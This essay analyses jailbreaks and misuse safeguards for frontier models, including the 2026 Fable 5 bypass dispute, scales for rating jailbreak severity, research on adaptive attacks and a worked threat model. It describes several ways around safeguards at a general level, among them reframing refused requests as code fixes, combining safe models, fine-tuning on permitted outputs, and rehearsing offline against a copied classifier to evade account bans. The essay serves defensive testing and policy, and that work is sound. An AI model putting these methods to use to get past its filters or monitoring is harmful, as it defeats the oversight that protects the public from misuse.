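On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The six-week delay in that title is a separate measure that moves the start of pretraining for the next Claude model from November to January, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

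The pause does not imply that the filters on existing models have failed. A filter with a fixed miss rate becomes less adequate as the model behind it improves, because each miss gives an attacker more. A more capable model may also interpret disguised requests that an older filter cannot. A provider therefore has to improve its filters with each generation of model just to keep the risk from growing.

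To show that its filters suffice for a particular model, a provider would need to measure how often they all fail on the same attack. It can do this by running every layer on every test attack, including those an earlier layer blocked, and reporting the share that would have passed them all. It would also need to have experts with automated tools attack the complete service, since attackers of that kind broke an earlier version after participants in the reward programme had failed to. These experts should have at least as much time and money as the most serious attackers the provider expects.

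To test the monitoring, testers need to misuse the model from ordinary accounts without the monitoring staff knowing. If they ran 60 independent campaigns and the staff caught them all, the rule of three would put the miss rate for campaigns of that kind below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The provider should also record how much harmful material the testers obtained in each campaign before they were stopped, because a ban counts as a detection even when it comes too late to keep the answer from an attacker.

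The provider would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed the model or loosened a filter. If experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in each new version with about the same effort, better filters would not be making attacks harder, even as the models behind them became more valuable to attackers.

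## What a successful bypass gives the attacker

No set of filters stops every attack, so a provider also has to judge how much harm a successful attack could do. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much harm a single bypass could do, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, Mythos stood out because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own, potentially running a whole attack. It was also the first model to complete both test ranges that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to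 measure hacking ability. Everyone else got Fable 5, which passed sensitive requests about cybersecurity or biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's records to check which model produced the answers.

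Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes the results in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

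Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

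Accounts of that Friday differ. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence the company had received as verbal and the bypass as narrow and non-universal, meaning that the technique did not unblock a wide range of harmful tasks.

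Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* attributes these terms to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

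### What came through the gap

Anthropic tested how much of Fable 5's output in the Amazon report other models could produce. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, though Anthropic's first statement did not mention this code. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not have got elsewhere.

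Many security specialists agreed, and about 100 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn reports that they described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris argued that the behaviour was not a bypass, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. But Fable 5 refused one wording of the task and accepted another, so the technique was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. According to Anthropic, the behaviour it unlocked was within the safety margin.

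Anthropic was judging its own product and had a strong commercial reason to find the bypass harmless. It ran the tests and chose the comparison models. Moussouris, who got Amazon's paper from Anthropic, believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The others who signed the letter had not seen the paper. Four days before the controls ended, CNAS still described the severity of the bypass as contested.

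Even a neutral tester could not have learned much more from the same code. Its flaws were either planted or already known, and Anthropic called the ones it had seen relatively simple. A test that every model passes cannot separate the strongest from the weakest. The comparison shows that Amazon's findings were of little use to an attacker, but it does not show what the same request would have produced on harder code. To find out, testers would need to collect vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other public models cannot, then count how many Fable 5 reveals when asked for repairs.

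The administration seems to have been more concerned with the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Someone who reasons this way can accept all of Anthropic's test results and still worry, because a trivial rewording got past the filters on a model that Anthropic calls the best at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a cleverer one might get further.

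Other outside testing gives some support to both sides. According to CNAS's summary, Fable 5's system card reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so AISI's must have fallen short of the company's standard for one. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, by 0DIN, reports that only 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Fable 5, against 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short. These counts are good evidence that Fable 5 resists more of the known techniques, but they don't show how useful the 11 were to an attacker.

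### The cost of the fix

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not.

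That figure covers one technique. Amazon's researchers got their result by rewording a request that Fable 5 had refused, so the block rate on further rewordings would be a better measure of the fix.

The fix is also less effective against Amazon's exact attack than you would expect from the figure. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8 answers, the attacker gets the same list. The new classifier can therefore make a real difference only on harder code, where Fable 5 finds vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 misses.

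Defenders also lose the most on that harder code. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the new classifier more often flags routine coding and debugging, which are defenders' daily work. She expects most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can turn to foreign models and models with public weights. Anthropic's post gives no rate for the extra false refusals, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the 99%.

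### A scale for severity

Companies and officials had no agreed way to rate Amazon's finding when it arrived. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if they misuse it | Widely available tools can do the same |
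| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at the first or second try, with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of each extreme. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A benign example of SQL injection, a classic attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

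Adding the scores is reasonable if each point stands for a multiplication. The harm from a jailbreak probably grows with the gain per use, the number of tasks it works on, and the number of people able to obtain and use it. If those factors multiply, their logarithms add:

log(harm) ≈ log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one below. This reading also explains why scoring stops when the gain is zero, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. But the total is a good guide to harm only if a point on each axis multiplies harm by about the same amount, which would be hard to establish before attackers have used many jailbreaks.

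Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same model behaviour would provide no capability gain and would drop to CJS-0.

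### Who sets the baseline

Log4Shell is easy to rate because everyone agrees that scanners can now find it. The rating for a new jailbreak can depend on what the assessor counts as already available.

Rival models are the hardest tools to account for, because an assessor could compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 either as the public normally gets it or after a jailbreak. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Using the jailbroken model sets a higher baseline and would make Fable 5's failures look milder. In June, Anthropic used the stricter comparison when it said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities it had seen "without requiring a bypass". The draft scale should require comparison with models that haven't been jailbroken, or at least make assessors report which comparison they used.

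The gain also depends on who is attacking. The scale gives its highest score to jailbreaks that help experts and a lower score to those that help only novices. A technique that lets thousands of unskilled people do what a few hundred experts can already do might therefore get a modest score for gain, even if some of the novices want to do harm and none of the experts do.

Resilient Cyber questions whether developers should own the scale. It argues that AI companies will face doubts about their credibility, as software vendors would if they rated their own vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author would prefer that an organization such as OWASP, the security nonprofit, own the scale, and discloses having helped found OWASP's competing system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it lasts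 through long agentic tasks, how many people can get hold of it, and how dangerous the content is.

A government assessor would have no product to protect but may have other biases. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had inflamed tensions because the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". If so, her supposed politics affected how officials received a technical review.

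An assessor can avoid the argument about baselines by leaving them out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10 with the formula

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F)

V is the share of companies whose models the technique affects, M the share of models, S the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F how faithfully the answers deliver what the attacker asked for. A technique that affects three companies out of five, seven models out of ten and two subjects out of three, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but it doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A technique that made every model recite textbook material perfectly on every subject would score 10. One that drew a new, working weapon design from one model out of ten, and could not be adapted to other subjects, would score 3.65.

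Neither formula includes what the jailbroken model is connected to. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. The developer cannot know every connection, so each business has to adjust the rating for itself. Resilient Cyber doubts that many will, because most businesses never made the equivalent adjustment for ordinary software flaws.

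### When small gains combine

Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and a jailbreak raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%. An assessor who looks at only one step sees a modest improvement, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from about 3% to 17%, more than fivefold.

If one technique helps with all five steps, the scale's breadth axis should reflect that. An assessor can also raise the level when several open findings are worse together, but only if the assessor knows about all of them. If an attacker uses a different technique on a different company's model at each step, no single company sees all the steps. Developers would have to share their low-rated findings with each other, or with a government office, before anyone could notice the combination.

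Gains can also accumulate over time. Suppose each new jailbreak lets attackers do 10% more than before, and the next is measured against that new baseline. Each gain looks minor, but after ten, attackers can do about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as much as they could at the start. To show this drift, assessors could report each gain twice, once against current tools and once against those available on a fixed date. But the fixed baseline would still rate Log4Shell as severe, although defenders have had years to patch it.

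### When the answer is worth less than it looks

A jailbroken model may comply but give a useless answer, which researchers call an empty jailbreak. The StrongREJECT paper found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse. This loss of quality is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because somebody would have to check whether a harmful procedure works.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. The researchers trained models to refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them, and graded the answers. They call the loss in accuracy the jailbreak tax. It ranged from little or no loss with the best jailbreaks to a 92% drop in mathematics accuracy with the worst. Because the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the models' original ability, the refusal training can have removed very little of it.

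Jailbreaks appear to degrade a model's performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five biology benchmarks. The average performance loss was 33.1% for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, and 7.7% for the strongest, Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 reasoned at its highest effort, nearly all the jailbreaks left its performance almost intact. Losses were larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, and a preliminary test of agentic work also found a substantial drop.

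When the attacker cannot check and retry each step, small losses in accuracy compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake 36% of the time. If its accuracy per step falls by 7.7%, to about 88%, it completes all twenty only 7% of the time.

The study measured the quality of answers separately from whether an attack works on the full service, and most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. It raises concern about one exception, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that UK AISI developed in February 2026. This attack beat deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss of quality. The study concludes that a developer should not count on a loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless it has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. This conclusion runs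 against the interest of the researchers' employer, which makes it more credible.

### Harm that needs no bypass

An attacker can sometimes get what they need from answers that the safeguards permit. Amazon's experiment comes close to this. Asking for a code repair is ordinary, and the patch is useful to honest programmers, but it also reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch, and it draws the line at having the model write the exploit automatically.

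How much an attacker gains by splitting a task into innocent questions depends on which parts of the task are hard. If 90% of the work in a project looks harmless and a model does all of it, the attacker has only a tenth of the work left, and the model has never given a harmful answer. But the attacker still can't complete the project if the hard part is in the remaining 10% and the filters block it.

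A less capable model with weak safeguards can sometimes supply the rest. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt paired capable, well-guarded models with weaker, more compliant ones. Together, the models produced hacking scripts and vulnerable code much more often than either did alone. A provider that tests only its own model will miss this, because that model's share of the work looks harmless.

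Permitted answers can also serve as training data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, fine-tuned open models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on hazardous chemistry. The share of the capability gap that this closed is

(score after training − score before) / (unrestricted frontier model's score − score before)

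and it came to about 40%. If the open model had scored 20 and the frontier model 70, for instance, training would have raised the open model to about 40. The result concerns one field, and a good score on paper does not mean that anyone could carry out the chemistry.

The trend in the same study matters more than the 40%. Open models improved more when they learned from a more capable frontier model and when they had more of its answers. A provider that releases a stronger model therefore makes this attack more effective, and filters for dangerous content cannot prevent it because each answer is harmless. Providers might slow it by detecting the large-scale collection of answers, as companies already do against distillation. The attack gets no score on a severity scale for jailbreaks because the attacker has not bypassed anything.

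### What an uplift study would need to show

Benchmarks measure what a model can write. To learn what people can do with it, researchers run uplift studies, which give volunteers a realistic task and compare those who have a model's help with those who don't. To measure the value of one bypass, a study would need four groups with the same time and similar skills:

- Group A has search engines, ordinary software and every public model except the one under test.
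- Group B also has that model, with its safeguards working.
- Group C has the model and a working jailbreak for it.
- Group D has a version of the model with no safeguards.

If each letter stands for the share of the group that completes the task, B − A is the help that attackers get from permitted answers, C − B is what the bypass adds, and D − C is what the safeguards still withhold after it. A study that compares only people using a jailbroken model with people using a search engine measures the sum of the first two quantities. Readers could then attribute to the bypass help that the model gives to everyone, or that a competitor's model would have given.

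Researchers should give group C the jailbreak, because the difficulty of finding one is a separate question. The volunteers should have to decide for themselves which answers to trust, as a real attacker would. Success should mean a practical result, such as breaking into an isolated test network or completing a laboratory procedure with a harmless substitute. Someone other than the developer should choose the tasks and group A's tools, and publish those choices before the results are in. The tasks must also be hard enough that group A often fails, or the study will have the same weakness as Amazon's test code.

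Sample size is the main obstacle. A study needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the 5% significance level. If a group has 20 people and none succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so a small study that finds no uplift is weak reassurance. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group, which is impractical for laboratory work. Researchers can instead break the task into stages that people complete more often and measure the uplift at each. They would still need some volunteers to attempt the whole task, because help with each stage is of little use to someone who cannot combine them.

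## Which attacker a safety test should stand for

Most safety tests simulate an attacker who still has to find a jailbreak, whereas researchers in an uplift study can give volunteers a working one. Testers disagree about how hard the attacker will try. Some send one prompt and stop, while others know exactly how the defence works and revise the attack for as long as it takes. A model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so a provider that reports a pass should say which kind of attacker the model withstood.

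### One prompt and no memory

The weakest of these attackers sends a single prompt and never follows up. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models this way for MLCommons, the group behind the AILuminate benchmark. They sent 264 harmful requests plainly, then sent them again rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Their main measure, the resilience gap, is

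share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Overall, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so near-perfect refusal of plain requests did not predict similar refusal under attack.

A provider with a small gap can claim that well-known tricks, each used once, rarely change its model's behaviour. Even that claim depends on the accuracy of the automated judge. When checked against human labels, the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe for any model, and the benchmark's figure under attack was half that. The labelled answers must have been unusually hard to judge, so their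 error rates cannot be used to correct the published scores.

Averaging over techniques can also hide one that works. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers on average under attack than when asked plainly. But FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested, and that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. The two tests used different requests and judges, but their results could both be correct. If one technique out of eleven always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is about 9%, but an attacker who knows which one to use succeeds every time.

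Maple and colleagues offer other explanations for the negative gaps. The models may not have understood the disguised requests, or the judge may not have decoded the answers. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which would not help against jailbreaks that look unfamiliar.

### One attempt with a proven attack

Gray Swan's tracker also reports the chance of a break in one attempt, but its competition-tested attacks include conversations of several turns as well as single prompts. In December 2026, the scores for the newest models tested were:

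| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, developers cannot simply train on them. The scores can therefore be used to compare models facing the same attacks, but they do not measure what a persistent attacker would achieve. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

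The average success rate per attempt also describes few real attackers. In Gray Swan's November competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, but they averaged more than 130 successes each.

Models that look alike on single prompts can differ when the attacker is able to continue the conversation. In Cisco's study *Proprietary Problems*, single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. A customer choosing between them for a chatbot would have learned little from the single-prompt rates.

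### Fluent text only

Some testers limit the kind of text an attacker may send. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, assume that the provider blocks text that looks like gibberish. Their filter uses a table of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. For eight consecutive tokens, w₁ to w₈, it calculates

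perplexity = [1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇)]^(1/7)

P(w₂|w₁) is the probability that w₂ follows w₁. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. The filter blocks a prompt if the perplexity of any eight-token stretch exceeds a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text stays under. The attacker sends one message, cannot prefill the answer or remove the system prompt, and has to account for the computing used.

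The strongest attack Boreiko and colleagues tried makes random changes to a string of tokens inside a fixed template. Without the filter, it succeeded on 89% of requests, averaged over ten open models. The filter caught nearly all of its prompts. When the researchers restricted the attack to token pairs that the filter would accept, it succeeded 82% of the time. A provider that tested the filter with only the original attack would have reported almost complete protection, even though the adapted attack's success rate was only seven points below the rate without the filter.

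A test like this can show what protection a fluency filter adds and how much compute an attacker needs to get around it. It applies only to services that run such a filter, and it leaves out attackers who work over several turns of conversation. For convenience, the researchers also gave attackers access to the model's weights, though only one of the five attacks needed it.

### Attackers who adapt

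In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, choosing the attack separately for each. Their automated attacks generate a prompt, score the result and use the score to write the next prompt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

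Ten of the twelve defences were against prompt injection, so the study is less direct evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests. But the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against an automatically optimised protective prompt and 100% against circuit breaking.

MELON, one of the prompt injection defences, relies on a secret second run of the model. It gives the model a substitute task in that run and checks whether the model repeats suspicious actions. An automated search got past the defence 76% of the time without knowing about the second run, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the method. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but it did not stop most attacks.

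These attackers had advantages that users of a hosted service lack. The search attack on filters, for example, had access to each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they left the cost to later work. Their results show that these defences are not robust, but they do not show what an attacker with $1,000 could do.

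People may still break a defence that survives automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust. A tester can report at most that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

Adaptive tests often mix the effects of learning and repetition. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the target did not. Success rates were 0% to 1% in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% within fifteen rounds. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed 14% of the time without any learning, so repetition alone might explain much of the rise. Giving a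 second attacker fifteen attempts without showing it the target's answers would separate the two effects.

Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a provider that tests with a single attacking model may miss more than half of the attacks that a mix of models would find.

White-box attackers are stronger still. If a model resists them, its provider can claim that the model withstood the attacks tried, but can't make a claim about the whole service, because these tests leave out the separate filters.

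### Whether tests should be realistic

Researchers who want realistic tests argue that attackers have limited money and patience. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits attackers to one message per attempt and gives each the same number of queries, on the grounds that queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones risk detection. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to attackers who try to copy a model, and each of its threat models describes one provider's interface at one point in time.

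Matching budgets also makes comparisons fairer. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations leave each attack with its original search settings, so one attack may look better only because it made more queries.

Critics reply that a realistic limit on the attacker can easily become an excuse for a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues object to testing with fixed collections of old prompts, because developers often use similar prompts to build the defence. They also argue that a defence that fails against a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours should not be considered secure in the sense that good encryption is.

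Results remain hard to interpret even when the attacks are stronger. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares language models with image classifiers. In the standard image test, an attacker may change each pixel by a small fixed amount, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak can be any text, and whether it succeeded is a matter of judgement. If an attacker pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text but the attacker learns nothing. A defence that uses the same judge as the test will get a perfect score even if it lets harmful text through. Providers also update their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a result.

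Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they are documenting a real vulnerability or studying a narrow problem they can define precisely. They also acknowledge the view that defences which work most of the time may be good enough in practice.

The critics are right about fixed attacks, since Boreiko and colleagues' filter and most of the twelve defences looked strong only until somebody designed an attack for them. But budgets still matter. If a test allows unlimited effort, a service that costs $50 to break gets the same result as one that costs $50,000, and that difference is important to a provider worried about ordinary criminals. A better test lets the attacker adapt and measures the success rate at several budgets.

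Testing against weak attackers is still useful because a failure against them is informative. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors only with published prompts and states that its attacker does not adapt. Missing those prompts is enough to show that a detector has a problem, but a detector that catches them all still needs to be tested against stronger attackers.

### What official guidance asks for

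The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a match between testers and attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring companies that sign the code to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include adapting rate limits, tools, fine-tuning and the amount of computation the model uses to answer. A provider that expects well-funded attackers would therefore need to test with more than a list of old prompts.

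Following the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also calls for continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life, so one test before release is not enough.

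American guidance is voluntary and more cautious about what testers can imitate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft published through NIST, says misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints. It warns that a developer may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge that a real attacker has. Some realistic tests would also be dangerous or unethical, such as trying to make a volatile substance. Testers must therefore use substitutes, and the draft cautions that the results may not carry over to real situations.

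In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that it took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Davies attributes such improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. A single score for the whole model would average over a well-defended subject and several neglected ones, which is a reason to test each kind of harm separately.

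### A worked threat model

In this example, an invented company hosts an assistant for science and coding, which users can reach through a website or an API. Filters check every request and answer, and the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests. Attackers have one dangerous technical question and want a correct answer that they could not get elsewhere. An expert decides whether they have succeeded. Every number in the example is illustrative, not an estimate for a real service.

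| | Casual user | Skilled individual with $1,000 | Group with many accounts and an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Website, one account | API, four accounts | API, many accounts, plus a model of its own for practice |
| Attempts before a ban (illustrative) | 5, then gives up | 80 | 200 |
| Chance that the filters pass an attempt (illustrative) | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the model then gives a correct harmful answer (illustrative) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
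| Chance per attempt (illustrative) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Resulting chance of success (illustrative) | 0.05% | 8% | 33% |
| Likely gain | Low: cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one | Moderate: can check code, but not laboratory work | High: has the staff and equipment to use the answer |

The chance per attempt is the product of the two rows above it. The skilled individual spends $800 on four accounts and $200 on 80 attempts. The group could open far more accounts, but after closing ten, the company notices that the accounts are connected and shuts the rest. The group's open model helps it find prompts that the assistant is less likely to refuse. This is plausible because CyberScoop's interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks found on small open models that worked directly on leading commercial ones.

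*TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, calculates the cost of one success by dividing the average amount spent by the success rate. For the skilled individual, that is $1,000 / 0.08, or about $12,500. This is more than twelve times the individual's budget, yet about one such attacker in thirteen succeeds. A provider should therefore not rule out attackers because they can't afford the average cost of a success.

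The number of successful attacks also depends on how many attackers of each kind try. If 100,000 casual users, 500 skilled individuals and two groups try in a year, the company should expect about 50 successes by casual users, 40 by skilled individuals, and fewer than one by a group. A single success by a group could still do more harm than the other 90 together. Testing only with casual prompts would miss that risk, but the company still needs those prompts to estimate how often casual users succeed, since expert testing reveals little about that.

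So far, the group can learn how the filters behave only by sending requests to the live service, and nearly every failure counts towards a ban. Now suppose the company built its filters by slightly retraining a classifier that anyone can download, and the group works out which one.

The group can now rehearse on its own computers and send only the prompts that its copy of the classifier accepts. Suppose this raises the share of attempts that pass the real filters from 2% to 60%. The assistant still gives a correct harmful answer to 10% of those, so the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.2% to 6%. Because the filters now block only 40% of attempts, each account lasts about 50 attempts. The group has a more than 90% chance of succeeding before it loses its first account.

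Account bans stop working because they relied on the company counting the group's failed attempts, and most of those now happen offline. Linking accounts doesn't help either, because the group probably needs only one. The filters still work as well as before against people who have not rehearsed, until someone publishes a prompt that works. If that prompt also succeeded 6% of the time for a casual user, five attempts would have a 27% chance of at least one success, up from 0.05%.

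A benchmark of old prompts would give the service the same score before and after the group identified the classifier. To detect the weakness, the company would have to give its testers a copy of that classifier, let them practise offline, and record how many accounts they lose before they succeed.
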